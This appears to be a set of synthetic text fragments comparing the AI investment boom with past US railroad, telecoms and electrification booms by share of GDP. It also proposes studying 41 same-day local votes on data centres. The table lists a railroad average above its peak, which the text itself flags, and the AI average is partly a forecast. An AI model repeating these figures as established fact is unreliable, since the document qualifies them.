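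| Boom in the United States | Average share of GDP | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Telecoms | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AI | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The AI boom is smaller than the railroad boom by one measure and much larger by the other. The railroad average is higher than the railroad peak, so the two sources must have counted different things. The AI average is partly a forecast because it runs to 2029. None of these booms came close to the 7% that Britain spent on railways in 1847.

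The railway and telecoms booms may also have both left behind something useful by chance. If half of all investment booms do so, two chosen at random would both do so one time in four. These two were not chosen at random, since people remember the railway boom partly because they still use the railways.

In each case several things also went wrong at once, so their effects are hard to separate. In 1845, 2000 and 2026, credit became more expensive while investors grew more doubtful that customers would pay, and we cannot know how 1847 would have gone with a good harvest. Past booms can still show what is possible. Railway construction rose for two years after investors lost faith, so continued building does not prove that a boom is sound or that it has a will of its own.

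Researchers could eventually learn more from the local votes than from the booms, because 41 votes took place on one day. They could compare places that restricted data centres with similar places that held no vote, since all of them faced the same interest rates, Congress and crisis at Nvidia. They could also follow the blocked projects to see whether developers moved, shrank or abandoned them.
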